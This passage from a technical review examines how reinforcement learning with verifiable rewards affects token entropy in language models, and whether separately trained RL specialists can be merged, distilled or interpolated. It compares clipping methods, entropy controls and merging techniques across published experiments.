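*Clipping* also affects entropy. GRPO stops raising a token's probability once the ratio of new to old probability exceeds 1 + ε, and stops lowering it once the ratio falls below 1 − ε. With the usual ε of 0.2, a correct token at 1% can rise to only about 1.2% before the limit applies. A token at 90% never reaches the limit, because it would need a probability of 108%. The upper limit therefore holds back only the less likely tokens. Clip-Higher, a popular remedy that is part of DAPO, raises the upper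 ε to 0.28 and leaves the lower one at 0.2.

*Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) isolates the effect of clipping by giving the model random rewards, so that there is nothing to learn. It proves that, under certain conditions, clipping at the upper limit lowers entropy and clipping at the lower limit raises it, and it finds the same effects in ordinary maths training. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) reports that entropy in its experiments contradicted the covariance prediction because of an interaction with clipping. The covariance formula describes a single unclipped update well, but it is not enough to predict entropy over a whole run.

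Jin and colleagues varied the clipping limits and found that entropy rose during training when they increased the upper ε to 0.28. It fell with every other setting, and fell most when they increased the lower ε to 0.28, which allows unlikely tokens to lose more probability. Doing more updates on each batch of answers made entropy fall faster with the usual limits and rise faster with Clip-Higher.

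The effect of Clip-Higher varies between training runs. In *Quantile Advantage Estimation*, Wu, Huang and colleagues (2025) used it to train Qwen3-8B-Base with DAPO. Entropy surged between steps 10 and 80 and remained high and unstable after step 100, while accuracy stopped improving. Verma found that it only delayed collapse in his search agent. In Cui and colleagues' maths runs, it raised entropy and accuracy early on, but training later became unstable and accuracy declined.

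An explicit entropy bonus is even harder to set. He and colleagues tried five weights on the same partly trained 7-billion-parameter model. At 0.0001, entropy still fell towards zero. At 0.0005, 0.001, 0.005 and 0.01, it eventually shot up and the model broke down. Cui and colleagues, however, found that 0.005 kept entropy stable on Qwen2.5-7B, though it didn't improve accuracy over other methods. The effect also depends on the data. With a weight of 0.001, entropy fell steadily on one set of maths problems and rose steadily on another.

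The range of safe weights may be narrow for long responses because the entropy bonus applies at every token. By rough arithmetic, one additional nat per token in a 5,000-token response is worth 2.5 points at a weight of 0.0005 and 0.5 points at 0.0001. A correct answer is worth 1 point before GRPO rescales it, so at the higher weight a model can gain more from becoming incoherent than from being right.

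Less varied training data also lowers entropy. Jin and colleagues trained models on subsets of their problems and found that entropy was lower with smaller subsets. At most sizes, choosing similar problems instead of random ones lowered it further. Yet a model trained on about 600 problems performed about as well as one trained on 17,000, so here too, entropy differed without a matching difference in ability.

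A KL penalty keeps entropy stable, and the theory of soft-optimal policies relies on it. But Cui and colleagues found that it reduced accuracy, and He and colleagues found that it pulled the model back towards its starting point in the second stage of training, so accuracy on AIME 2024 barely improved. They left it out of their released models. Developers therefore have a practical reason to drop the penalty, even though it would make the models' probabilities easiest to combine.

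### What average token entropy leaves out

Two models with the same average entropy can distribute it very differently across tokens. In a 1,000-token response, for example, one model might have an entropy of 0.02 nats at 950 tokens and 1 nat at the other 50. Its average is 0.069 nats, and the 50 uncertain tokens account for 72% of the total. Another model might have 0.069 nats at every token. The first model still has almost three effective options at each of its 50 uncertain tokens, while the second has barely more than one at any token.

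Real models look more like the first. *Reasoning with Exploration* (2025) finds consistently higher entropy at words that direct or connect steps of reasoning, such as "first", "because" and "however". Entropy is also higher when a model checks its work or corrects a mistake. According to *PEAR* (2025), Wang and colleagues showed that most of RLVR's effect comes from changes at a minority of high-entropy tokens. Two reasoning models from the same base are also most likely to disagree at those tokens, so entropy at those tokens is more relevant to combining policies than average entropy.

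But high entropy does not guarantee useful variety. In the run by Wu and colleagues where entropy surged, the uncertain tokens at step 20 included many words such as "wait" and "perhaps", but by step 80 they were mostly formulaic words such as "so" and "let". Average entropy remained high while the model settled into fixed templates, so a developer watching only the entropy curve would have concluded that the model was exploring more.

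The average also changes little when the model loses rare alternatives. If the probability of one of two options falls from 1% to 0.01%, entropy drops by only 0.055 nats. That option's log-probability drops by 4.6, which could easily determine which option is more probable when two models' probabilities are multiplied. A flat entropy curve late in training therefore does not show that the model has stopped losing alternatives.

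Average token entropy also doesn't directly measure how many different solutions a model can produce. Jin and colleagues report a strong positive correlation between entropy and the diversity of responses during training, but the two can change by very different amounts. In the experiment by Cheng and colleagues described in the previous section, training reduced the average number of strategies per question by less than a fifth, while the models in the runs of Cui and colleagues lost nearly all their token entropy. The two experiments used different models, so the comparison is only suggestive.

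Before training, the model used by Jin and colleagues generally gave its correct responses higher average token probabilities than its incorrect ones. GRPO raised both averages and narrowed the gap between them. Rewarding the model for low entropy made this overconfidence worse, and rewarding it for high entropy reduced it. These results link the problem to entropy collapse and are a bad sign for any method that relies on probabilities to tell good options from bad ones, though they do not test soft optimality.

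The choice of questions used to measure entropy also matters. *Rethinking Entropy Interventions in RLVR* (2025) finds that average entropy on the training questions generalises well to test questions. But Jin and colleagues measured entropy on the text of the questions themselves and saw it fall more in the training domain than outside it. A maths specialist and a coding specialist may each keep more of their entropy in the other's domain, which would make them easier to combine than one would expect from their training curves.

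### Methods that hold entropy up

Since a few tokens account for much of the fall in entropy, Cui and colleagues designed two methods that act only on these tokens. Both methods score each token by taking its log-probability minus the batch average and multiplying that by its advantage minus the batch average. Clip-Cov randomly selects tokens with very high scores, amounting to 0.02% of all tokens, and leaves them out of the update. KL-Cov keeps the highest-scoring tokens in the update but penalises changes to their probabilities. The penalty applies to the top 0.2% of tokens for the 7-billion-parameter model and the top 0.02% for the 32-billion-parameter one.

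The table gives the results for Qwen2.5 models. The averages are simple means of the seven published maths scores and differ by up to 1.3 points from the averages printed in the paper.

| Method | 7B, average of seven benchmarks | 32B, average of seven benchmarks | 32B, AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 39.1 | 45.2 | 21.8 |
| GRPO with Clip-Higher | 39.8 | 46.5 | 35.6 |
| GRPO with Clip-Cov | 41.7 | 50.6 | 32.3 |
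| GRPO with KL-Cov | 41.1 | 51.6 | 36.8 |

KL-Cov kept entropy more than ten times higher than plain GRPO did once entropy under GRPO had levelled off. Accuracy was also higher, so the models no longer followed the law that Cui and colleagues had fitted to runs without entropy control. The comparison probably overstates the new methods' advantage somewhat, because all the runs made eight updates per batch, which tends to make plain GRPO collapse quickly. Cui and colleagues also found no consistent relationship between the entropy level they maintained and the model's accuracy.

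In 2026, Verma trained his search agent with both Clip-Cov and Clip-Higher. Entropy oscillated around 0.73 nats, then drifted down to about 0.64 by step 750 without collapsing. Accuracy on one set of about 36 questions rose by 8.4 percentage points between steps 500 and 750, which is only three more correct answers. The run is better evidence that Clip-Cov can control entropy outside maths than that it improves accuracy.

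He and colleagues kept the entropy bonus but let its weight vary. The weight increases slightly at each step while entropy is below a target, and when entropy is above the target, the weight decreases and the bonus switches off. With a target of 0.2 nats, this method generally kept Skywork-OR1-Math-7B's entropy at or above the target through all stages of training, while accuracy on AIME 2024 steadily improved. Jin and colleagues later used the method in the experiment that held entropy at its original level.

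Wu and colleagues replace GRPO's baseline, the group's mean reward, with the K-quantile of the group's rewards. With K = 0.4, the baseline is 0 for questions that the model gets right at most 60% of the time, so the model learns only from its correct answers to those questions. On easier questions the baseline is 1, and it learns only from its mistakes.

The covariance formula implies that a higher baseline always makes the one-step change in entropy more positive. A baseline of 0 therefore protects most against an entropy surge on hard questions, and a baseline of 1 protects most against collapse on easy ones. Wu and colleagues prove this for a simplified setting with one action per response. In practice, their method steadied entropy on Qwen3-8B-Base, and accuracy kept rising past the earlier plateau. With a well-chosen K, about 80% of responses had no effect on the update.

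*Flexible Entropy Control in RLVR with a Gradient-Preserving Perspective* (2026) sorts updates into four kinds, by whether a token is likely (above 0.7) or unlikely (0.3 or below) and whether its probability is rising or falling. Two kinds lower entropy and two raise it, so a developer can steer entropy in either direction by limiting different kinds. According to the paper, this control is worthwhile because entropy otherwise limits the size of the final policy gradient, which leaves a collapsed model with little to learn from.

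### Whether compute or the recipe determines entropy

The experiments on updates per batch show most clearly that compute does not lower entropy by itself. Additional updates raised or lowered it depending on whether the upper clipping limit was 0.2 or 0.28. Entropy also collapsed almost immediately in runs that reused their data, but lasted far longer in the 2,700-step run by He and colleagues. The training recipe determines whether entropy rises or falls and how quickly, and compute determines how far it changes.

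Without deliberate control, entropy usually falls during training. It fell even in the single-update runs, though more slowly. But He and colleagues found that faster collapse generally goes with worse test results, so developers planning a long run have a strong incentive to prevent it. Among released models, those with the most reinforcement learning might therefore have *more* entropy than those from shorter, less careful runs.

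That would not necessarily make them easy to combine. Clip-Higher, Clip-Cov and an adaptive bonus keep probability spread out, but none ensures a soft-optimal model. They address the second and third steps of the argument better than they address the loss of information in the probabilities.

The largest model in these experiments has 32 billion parameters, and most of the runs date from 2025. The developers of the leading closed models do not appear to have published those models' entropy curves, or enough about their clipping limits, data reuse and penalties to infer them. Even a published average entropy would be of little use without separate figures for the branching tokens, measured on the same questions at several points in the run.

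## Whether separately trained reasoning models can be merged

When specialist models are trained with reinforcement learning (RL) on different tasks from the same starting model, merging their weights often preserves most of what they learned. In one controlled comparison, the merged model was about as good as a model trained on all the tasks together. But merged pairs of public maths models from different groups scored below both parent models. None of the five main merging studies was designed to test how entropy or the amount of RL affects merging, so they do not directly show whether composition error grows with compute.

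### How merging works

Every merging method here begins with the task vectors and differs in how it adds them to the starting model's weights. *Averaging* adds their mean. *Task arithmetic* adds their sum, multiplied by a factor λ that the developer chooses. *TIES*, as McClendon (2026), in *When Model Merging Rivals Joint Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning*, sets out, has three steps:

1. In each task vector, keep the largest changes and set the others to zero.
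2. For each weight, add up the remaining changes. The sign of the total determines whether the merged model raises or lowers that weight.
3. Average only the changes with that sign, leaving out the zeros.

The table applies each method to an invented model with four weights. TIES keeps the three largest changes in each task vector.

| | Weight A | Weight B | Weight C | Weight D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
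| First task vector | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.02 | 0.5 |
| Second task vector | 0.2 | −0.5 | 0.6 | 0.02 |
| Averaging | 0.3 | −0.1 | 0.31 | 0.26 |
| Task arithmetic, λ = 0.7 | 0.42 | −0.14 | 0.43 | 0.36 |
| TIES | 0.3 | −0.5 | 0.6 | 0.5 |

Averaging nearly cancels the change to B, where the tasks conflict, and roughly halves the changes to C and D, which matter to only one task each. TIES keeps the changes to C and D at full strength and keeps only the larger change to B. Another method, DARE, drops some changes at random and scales up the rest to compensate. Developers often combine it with TIES.

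### Why the divergence bound does not carry over

The bound from Haarnoja and colleagues depends on the divergence between policies' action probabilities, whereas merging combines the networks' weights. Two networks can have identical outputs but different weights, for example if one has the same internal units in a different order. Their divergence is zero, but averaging their weights would probably produce a much worse policy. Overlap between policies therefore doesn't guarantee a good merge, although this failure is unlikely when both models are trained from the same starting model.

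If the updates are small enough that the logits respond linearly to changes in the weights, adding two task vectors also adds the two models' logit changes. Averaging the weights then gives the geometric average of their next-token probabilities, which is the token-by-token product discussed earlier and has the same problems. Larger updates break this linearity and add further error.

Most merging experiments also test something easier than AND composition. Each question is rewarded for either maths or coding, so the merged model only has to answer as the matching specialist would, without finding a compromise between the two rewards. Suppose the coding specialist answers maths questions much as the starting model did. In the linear case, averaging the two specialists halves the maths specialist's logit changes on those questions. If that specialist is soft-optimal, the effect resembles doubling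 β. The merged model is then weaker at maths than the maths specialist, even though the two specialists never favoured conflicting answers.

### Specialists in different tasks

*Enough Is as Good as a Feast* (Ren, Lu and colleagues, 2026) compares specialists trained with GRPO and specialists trained by supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example answers. The experiments used Llama-3.1-8B and five tasks. The researchers merged the specialists two at a time and averaged each task's score over its pairings with the other tasks. The table shows the scores before and after merging with TIES.

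| Task | Supervised | After merging | GRPO | After merging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths | 61.9 | 56.8 (−8%) | 64.6 | 63.3 (−2%) |
| Coding | 60.5 | 58.0 (−4%) | 65.6 | 64.3 (−2%) |
| Following instructions | 63.9 | 47.5 (−26%) | 90.0 | 90.0 (0%) |
| Logic puzzles | 86.2 | 35.8 (−58%) | 85.2 | 64.6 (−24%) |
| Ranking | 52.8 | 51.3 (−3%) | 55.7 | 53.1 (−5%) |

The GRPO specialists lost 7.1% on average after merging, and puzzles account for four-fifths of that loss. The paper reports an average loss of 19% for the supervised specialists, but its average for the unmerged models doesn't match the five scores beside it. With the correct average, the loss is 23%. The loss also depends on the merging method. With plain averaging, the GRPO specialists lost 17% overall and 56% on puzzles.

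The advantage of RL held for two other algorithms, PPO and REINFORCE++, and for base models with 3 and 24 billion parameters, but these tests covered only maths, coding and instruction following.

The training setup may exaggerate the advantage. Before RL, Ren and colleagues fine-tuned the base model on maths, coding and instruction data so that it could follow basic instructions. When merged, specialists that share this starting model can lose what RL added and still keep the abilities they had before it. The GRPO specialists lost the most on puzzles and ranking, neither of which was in the fine-tuning data. The paper's tables don't give the starting model's scores, so one can't calculate how much of the gain from RL survived merging.

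Ren and colleagues ruled out the possibility that the supervised models' losses occurred because those models are sensitive to any change in their weights. They moved each specialist's weights towards the merged model and, separately, the same distance in a random direction. The random change did little harm to either kind of specialist, but moving towards the merged model harmed the supervised specialists and not the RL ones.

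They attribute the difference partly to update size. In maths, the task vector had a length of 6.50 after supervised training and 0.78 after RL. Supervised training on the model's own correct answers gave 2.36, which suggests that learning from its own outputs accounts for much of the difference. *Decouple before Integration* (2026) reports that supervised and RLVR task vectors differ in size by an even larger factor, about 30, and that this makes standard methods unreliable for merging one kind with the other.

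### Why updates may shrink as training continues

Ren and colleagues argue that RL stops changing a model once it is good enough, which is what their paper's title refers to. The size of each update depends on the advantages. For a reward of 0 or 1 and a success rate of p, the average absolute advantage is 2p(1 − p), which falls from 0.5 at p = 50% to 0.18 at 90% and 0.02 at 99%. Dividing the advantages by the standard deviation of the rewards, as GRPO does, slows the decline, giving 1, 0.6 and 0.2 at the same success rates. Supervised training doesn't scale its updates by an advantage, so it keeps moving the model towards the example answers however well the model already does.

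This is the best theoretical reason to doubt that merging gets steadily worse with more RL. But smaller steps still add to the total distance, so under this argument a task vector would still grow, only more slowly. The proof also assumes that the model converges to the best possible reward. A developer who keeps supplying questions at the edge of the model's ability would keep the advantages large.

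Entropy collapse also slows the movement of the weights, which the argument from overlap leaves out. A collapsed model learns little from questions that it always answers the same way, even if the answer is wrong. Collapse should make multiplying probabilities harder because it removes alternatives from the policy, but the slower weight movement could make merging weights easier.

### Merging compared with joint training

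Composition error is measured against joint training, so a merged model that retains a specialist's score does not necessarily have a low composition error. In *Consolidating RLVR Capabilities Across Domains*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2026) compared merging with joint training for two Qwen3 models and five domains: maths, science, coding, instruction following and software tool use. They trained one specialist per domain and merged all five by task arithmetic with λ = 0.6. For joint training, they trained a single model on a mixture of the same data. They also distilled the specialists into one model, a method covered at the end of this section. The overall figures in the table are averages over eight benchmarks. IFBench is one of the two that test instruction following.

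| Model | 4B, overall | 4B, IFBench | 8B, overall | 8B, IFBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 57.0 | 30.3 | 42.0 | 25.9 |
| Separate specialists | 63.9 | 49.0 | 53.8 | 42.8 |
| Merged specialists | 63.7 | 41.0 | 53.7 | 37.0 |
| Joint training | 62.3 | 39.8 | 54.6 | 37.9 |
| Distilled specialists | 63.3 | 47.3 | 53.2 | 42.8 |

The merged model beat joint training by 1.4 points at 4B and trailed it by 0.9 at 8B, so the average composition error was close to zero. Merging lost part of what the instruction specialist had learned, but joint training lost about as much. A combined model can therefore score below a specialist because it is hard to fit everything into one model, or because of how training is split across tasks, rather than because of the merging.

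Relations between the domains explain some of the pattern. Maths, science and coding training helped one another, and the merged model equalled or beat the specialists on every benchmark in those domains. The instruction specialist got little help from the others, and the merge used its update at only 60% strength. The merged models kept 57% and 66% of its gain on IFBench, and between 75% and 95% on the other instruction benchmark and the tool benchmark.

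When Wu, Yang and colleagues allowed 32 attempts per problem on AIME, the merged, jointly trained and distilled models were all indistinguishable from the starting model. Merging had therefore not changed which problems the model could solve.

McClendon also compared merging with joint training, but on a much smaller scale. He trained Qwen3-8B on AppWorld, a benchmark of tasks across several simulated apps. One specialist learned from the easiest tasks, another from tasks of medium difficulty, and a joint model from both sets. Training lasted only about ten RL iterations, and he merged the two specialists at iteration 5, when their training reward peaked. He then tested each model on 168 new tasks.

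| Model | Tasks completed | Average share of checks passed |
|---|---|---|
| Specialist in easy tasks | 12.5% | 0.379 |
| Specialist in middling tasks | 13.7% | 0.523 |
| Joint training | 16.1% | 0.539 |
| Merged with TIES | 14.3% | 0.446 |
| Merged with RAM+ | 15.5% | 0.459 |

RAM+ is a merging method designed for RL agents. The joint model completed 27 tasks and the RAM+ merge completed 26. The joint model's completion rate was not significantly different from that of either merged model (p = 0.66 for TIES and 1.00 for RAM+), but it was also not significantly different from that of the specialist in middling tasks. A test this small would detect only a large difference.

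The result is clearer for the share of checks passed, on which both merged models did significantly worse than joint training, by 15% to 17% (p = 0.001 and 0.005). McClendon warns against reading much into this, because he trained each model only once and the merged models rank differently against the specialist in middling tasks depending on the measure. But the share of checks passed is the reward the models were trained on, so the gap is composition error in the strict sense. His experiment is better described as weak evidence of a moderate error than as evidence that merging matches joint training.

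### Merging public models

Developers who merge models from other groups can't control how those models were trained. In *Behavior Knowledge Merge in Reinforced Agentic Models*, Yuan, Shi and colleagues (2026) merged three public agents based on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct: CURE for coding, ToolRL for tool use and MemAgent for working with long documents. The table gives the mean of four scores in each domain.

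| Domain | Base model | Matching specialist | Task arithmetic | TIES | RAM+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 32.3 | 40.7 | 42.1 | 41.5 | 42.8 |
| Using tools | 55.2 | 73.6 | 61.6 | 62.4 | 77.1 |
| Long documents | 58.6 | 78.9 | 71.1 | 76.2 | 79.7 |

Over all twelve scores, TIES lost 6.8% relative to the matching specialists, close to the 7.1% that Ren and colleagues found. The loss was mostly in tool use. Coding is a poor test of merging here because MemAgent alone scored as high on it as CURE.

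If only one of three agents changed a weight, averaging leaves a third of that change. Yuan and colleagues call this signal dilution and developed RAM+ to prevent it. When they deliberately shrank such changes to a third of their size, performance in the agent's own domain fell sharply. RAM+ averages the changes that several agents share and keeps those that only one agent made, scaling them up by at most 20%. The merged model outscored the matching specialists in every domain, although some of the gains were measured on few questions. The rise from 58.3% to 70.8% on one tool benchmark appears to be three more correct answers out of 24.

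Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) got far worse results in *Sparsity Curse*. They mainly merged pairs of public models that had both been trained on maths. The table shows the accuracy of their 7-billion-parameter models on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, and on MATH, a harder set.

| Pair | GSM8K, mean of parents | Averaging | TIES | MATH, mean of parents | Averaging | TIES |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
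| First and second RL models | 89.1 | 82.4 | 74.9 | 76.3 | 63.0 | 55.0 |
| First and third RL models | 85.8 | 83.0 | 81.9 | 75.1 | 63.3 | 62.9 |
| Second and third RL models | 87.5 | 78.4 | 74.8 | 78.8 | 60.8 | 57.3 |
| Two supervised models | 86.5 | 94.2 | 90.9 | 58.5 | 71.9 | 71.1 |

The base model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, scored 86.0 on GSM8K and 71.5 on MATH. Every merged RL model in the table scored lower, even though its parent models had improved on the base. Dilution can't easily explain this, because weakening two useful updates should leave the merged model's scores somewhere between those of the base and the parents.

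A new method reduced the damage. When two models' updates to a weight have opposite signs, it keeps the update from the model whose outputs are more sensitive to that weight. It raised the first merged pair's scores to 86.6 on GSM8K and 70.8 on MATH, still below those of both parent models.

The exact numbers may be unreliable. A coding model that Wu, Li and colleagues also used scored 4.8% on GSM8K but 57.3% on the harder MATH, which suggests that some scores partly measure whether the test software recognised the answer's format. Among their 1.5-billion-parameter models, two different merged pairs have identical scores to two decimal places on both benchmarks, which looks like a copying error. The losses are too large and consistent to dismiss on these grounds, but some of them could come from correct answers in a format the software didn't recognise.

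### Sparse and nearly orthogonal updates

RLVR often leaves most of a model's weights almost untouched. Wu, Li and colleagues found that between 47% and 86% of the weights in their RL models had moved by no more than 0.00001, compared with 2% to 60% in their supervised models. The share of weights changed varied even more among the agents that Yuan and colleagues merged, from 3.2% in CURE to 46.2% in ToolRL and 54.3% in MemAgent.

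The updates also point in different directions. The cosine similarity of two task vectors is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles, or *orthogonal*. Wu, Li and colleagues found values near zero in almost every layer of the RL models they compared. They take this to mean that each model had found its own shortcut to the right answers, and that averaging damages both. McClendon measured 0.06 to 0.10 between his two specialists and considers this harmless, because updates in unrelated directions should interfere little with each other.

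Neither interpretation follows from the cosine alone. Two random directions in a space with billions of dimensions are almost always nearly orthogonal, so we would expect unrelated updates to be nearly orthogonal too. McClendon got cosines below 0.0001 for random updates of the same shape as his. Whether a coding update harms maths depends on how sensitive the maths answers are to the weights it changes, and the cosine between the coding and maths updates doesn't measure that sensitivity.

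The effect of orthogonality also depends on the merging method. Averaging two orthogonal updates halves each one, while adding them at full strength preserves both. McClendon cites conflicting evidence on cosine similarity from earlier work. In one experiment, making task vectors more similar while holding each model's performance fixed ruined the merged model. Another study found only a weak correlation between cosine similarity and the benefit of merging. Wu, Yang and colleagues, by contrast, found that related domains had more similar task vectors and merged better than domains with nearly orthogonal ones.

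### Why the studies disagree

The table lists the main differences between the experiments. Low-rank training adds a small trainable component to each layer and leaves the original weights fixed.

| Study | Tasks | Source of the models | Weights trained | Baseline for the loss | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ren and colleagues | Five different tasks | One group | All, judging by the settings | Each specialist | 7.1% loss with TIES |
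| Wu, Yang and colleagues | Five different domains | One group | All, and low-rank | Specialists and joint training | Within 1.4 points of joint training |
| Yuan and colleagues | Coding, tools and long documents | Several groups | All | Each specialist | 6.8% loss with TIES, 3% gain with RAM+ |
| Wu, Li and colleagues | Mostly maths with maths | Several groups | All, judging by the updates | Mean of the two parents | Losses of 4 to 21 points with TIES at 7B |
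| McClendon | Two difficulty levels of one benchmark | One group | Low-rank | Joint training | No significant difference in tasks completed |

The large losses most likely occurred because both parents had learned the same task in different ways. Two maths models have each changed how they answer maths questions, so any conflict between them shows up on every maths question. A coding specialist has had less reason to change its maths answers. Coming from different groups matters less on its own, because Yuan and colleagues' agents also came from several groups and lost only a moderate amount. But with only one study of each kind, we can't separate the effect of the task from the other differences between the models, including how long they had trained.

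Specialists can merge well without low-rank training. Wu, Yang and colleagues trained both low-rank and fully trained specialists, and merging the fully trained ones scored about a point higher than merging the low-rank ones at both model sizes.

Using the parents' mean score as the baseline makes the contrast between supervised and RL models in *Sparsity Curse* look larger than it is. One of the two supervised 7B parents scored only 45.5 on MATH, which lowered the mean. The model merged by averaging the pair scored 71.9, which was 13 points above the mean but only 0.4 above the better parent. The merged supervised pair of 1.5B models also lost accuracy on MATH, by 4 to 14 points depending on the method. Wu, Li and colleagues acknowledge that supervised and RL models with the same base are hard to find, which limits how well they could control the comparison.

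### Whether longer training makes merging harder

Two of the studies tracked task vectors during RL without merging models from different stages. Wu, Li and colleagues found that updates became less sparse as PPO training continued, so two specialists would change more of the same weights. In McClendon's runs, the task vectors grew about fourfold in length between the first and ninth iterations, and the cosine between them rose from 0.002 to 0.103. Both trends could increase interference. However, nine iterations is very little RL, and McClendon had no useful later checkpoints to merge because the specialists' training reward fell after iteration 5.

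The experiments that did vary training length used supervised learning. In *Are we Merging the Right Models?*, Kozodoi, Afolabi and Butler (2026) trained low-rank Qwen 3.5 specialists with up to 4 billion parameters in five domains. They saved checkpoints from a quarter to five times each specialist's best training length, meaning the one with the lowest error on held-out examples. At five times the best length, plain averaging had lost 14 to 23 points of accuracy. TIES did best with specialists trained past their best length, scoring 2.5 to 8.7 points higher than it did with specialists trained to that length.

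Kozodoi and colleagues also measured the *loss barrier*, which is how far error rises above two specialists' average error along the straight line between their weights. The barrier grew steadily with training length but stayed moderate. They conclude that the main problem with long training is noise specific to each specialist, which TIES removes by discarding small and conflicting weight changes.

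*From Memorization to Parameter Interference* (2025) found no such exception for TIES. Training its language specialists for 2,048 steps instead of 256 raised their accuracy from 78.2% to 81.9%, but lowered the merged model's accuracy by at least 2.4 points with every merging method. Kozodoi and colleagues suggest that differences in the models and in the size of the low-rank component may explain the disagreement.

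These results show that further training can improve every specialist but make the merged model worse, so composition error can grow with training. They are only indirect evidence about RLVR, because the supervised specialists were trained repeatedly on a fixed set of examples until they overfitted, while RL generates new answers and makes smaller updates. The RL merging studies also did not examine the role of entropy, so even if training length had a clear effect, we could not tell whether falling entropy or growing task vectors had caused it.

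### Distilling specialists into one model

Several 2026 technical reports on open-weight models describe a different way to combine RL specialists, called *multi-teacher on-policy distillation*. It extends the practice that Lambert described at Kimi and DeepSeek. The student generates a response to a question, and the specialist for that domain acts as the teacher, assigning a probability to each token in the response. Training minimises the KL divergence from the student to the teacher, averaged over those tokens.

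*Motif 3* (2026) combines seven specialists this way, and *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) combines twelve. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) uses two, one for reasoning and agentic tasks and one for helpfulness, safety and conversation. The method needs a lot of hardware. Solar's twelve teachers have 250 billion parameters each and don't all fit on the accelerators at once, so its developers keep copies in ordinary memory and load each teacher when a question requires it.

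The developers give mostly practical reasons. The Beam team could train and evaluate each expert independently before combining them. According to *MNN-Pocket-0.3B Technical Report* (2026), joint RL has to reconcile updates that may compete, and training on domains one after another may make the result depend on their order. The Solar developers rejected the simpler option of fine-tuning the student on the teachers' responses, because the student would never learn to recover from its own mistakes.

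Some developers still merge weights. Yuan and colleagues point to UI-TARS-2, a computer-use agent whose developers trained specialists by RL and interpolated their weights. Others use merging as a first step. *Strong Starts, Simple Recipes* (2026) merges five specialists to create the student, then distils the same specialists into it. *Branch and Consolidate* (2026) does something similar because merging raises the overlap between student and teachers, but it describes the gains from merging alone as less reliable for large language models.

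In the comparison by Wu, Yang and colleagues, distillation preserved the instruction specialist's gains much better than merging, but the distilled model did not outperform its teachers on average. Merging took minutes once the specialists were trained. Distillation took less than a fifth of the computation used for separate RL in each domain, in addition to the computation used to train the specialists. Joint training needed no specialists and took about 0.6 times as much computation as separate RL.

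Distillation avoids the problem of overlap between specialists because each question has only one teacher. If two teachers scored the same response, the student would learn to approximate the product of their probabilities, and low overlap would matter again. Even with one teacher, overlap between the student and that teacher matters. A token with probability 10% under the student and 0.01% under the teacher has a log-ratio of 6.9, so a nearly certain teacher penalises most alternatives heavily. The student therefore tends to inherit its teacher's low entropy, and distillation does not restore alternatives the teacher has lost.

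## Whether checkpoints from one long run can be interpolated

The specialists in the previous section came from separate training runs. Checkpoints from a single run should be easier to combine, because training has already moved the model from one to the other. For much of training, weights and token probabilities follow roughly straight paths, and mixing closely related models can change their behaviour gradually. But there is little evidence from very long runs. In the most striking result, a fused model answered only four more questions correctly, out of 120, than the best measured checkpoint in its run.

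### What counts as smooth

Interpolation is *smooth* if a small change in the mixing weight λ produces a small, predictable change in behaviour. A developer could then adjust λ to make, for example, a model's answers slightly shorter. Finding one good model between two others is much easier than achieving smooth interpolation, because someone who tries nine values of λ and keeps the best needs only one to work. The score at that value doesn't predict what happens at the next one.

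Some claims about interpolation are closer to the weaker kind. *System 1&2 Synergy via Dynamic Model Interpolation* (2026) mixes an instruct model, which answers directly, with a "thinking" model, which reasons at length first. It argues that the loss of any mixture is at most the larger of the two models' losses plus a small margin. If those losses are 0.2 and 0.3, a mixture's loss could jump between 0.1 and 0.3 as λ changes without breaking this bound. The argument also assumes that a shared pre-trained ancestor guarantees the bound. This is doubtful, because the merged maths models in the previous section had a common base and still scored below both parents.

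Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Model Interpolation for Efficient Reasoning*, observed three stages with distinct reasoning behaviours as they interpolated from an instruct model to a thinking one, which suggests that behaviour changes unevenly along the way. A well-chosen mixture beat more sophisticated merging methods. *ThinkSwitch* (2026) also mixes these two kinds of model and treats compatibility as a core limitation, because it assumes that interpolation works between checkpoints from the same model family, not between arbitrary models.

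When two checkpoints have low entropy, a small change in how they are mixed can change the policy abruptly. Suppose that mixing their weights also mixes their logits, as it does when updates are small, and that they disagree about whether the next token should be A or B. The first gives B a logit 2 higher than A's, and the second does the reverse. Each checkpoint then has an entropy of 0.37 nats at this token, and raising λ, the second checkpoint's share of the mix, from 0.4 to 0.6 raises the probability of A from 40% to 60%. If the logits differ by 20 instead, each checkpoint has almost no entropy at this token, and the same change in λ raises the probability of A from 2% to 98%.

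The answers to different questions would flip at different values of λ, so a benchmark average might change gradually and hide these jumps.

### Interpolating back to the start

An early experiment moved a trained model back towards its starting point. Ramé, Ferret and colleagues (2024), in *WARP*, trained the Gemma "7B" model as a conversational agent, using a learned reward model instead of verifiable rewards. They ran the training twice with the prompts in a different order and merged the two results. Then they interpolated between the initial weights and the merged ones:

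θ = (1 − η)θ_init + ηθ_merged

At η = 1, the model has a high reward but a large KL divergence from the initial model. Lowering η reduces both, but the divergence falls proportionally faster because, for small updates, the gain in reward is roughly proportional to η and the KL divergence to η². Setting η = 0.3 would therefore keep about 30% of the gain with about 9% of the divergence.

At a given KL divergence, the interpolated models earned more reward than the checkpoints from either training run, so interpolation did more than undo some of the training. If both runs had followed the same straight line, moving back along it would only have reproduced earlier checkpoints.

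Ramé and colleagues also varied the length of training, up to 9,000 steps. Longer runs gave better models at high divergence and, with a smaller η, at low divergence too. More reinforcement learning therefore made interpolation more useful, the opposite of what the entropy argument predicts. However, these runs penalized KL divergence from a slowly updated average of the policy, so the model could gradually move away from its starting point but could not change as freely as one trained without a penalty.

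### Straight paths in weights and outputs

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Dynamics in the RLVR Training of Large Language Models*, studied how a model's weights change during RLVR. For each weight that changed, they fitted a straight line to its value against the training step. They measured the fit with R², the share of the variation that the line explains. An R² of 1 means that every point is on the line.

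The researchers measured outputs in a similar way. They had the starting model write 64 solutions to each of a set of AIME 2024 problems and kept these texts fixed. At every checkpoint, they calculated the log-probability of each token given the text before it, and they fitted a line to the results. Fixing the text separates changes in the probabilities the model assigns from changes in what it writes. But the measurements cover only the starting model's solutions, and a heavily trained model may mostly write different text.

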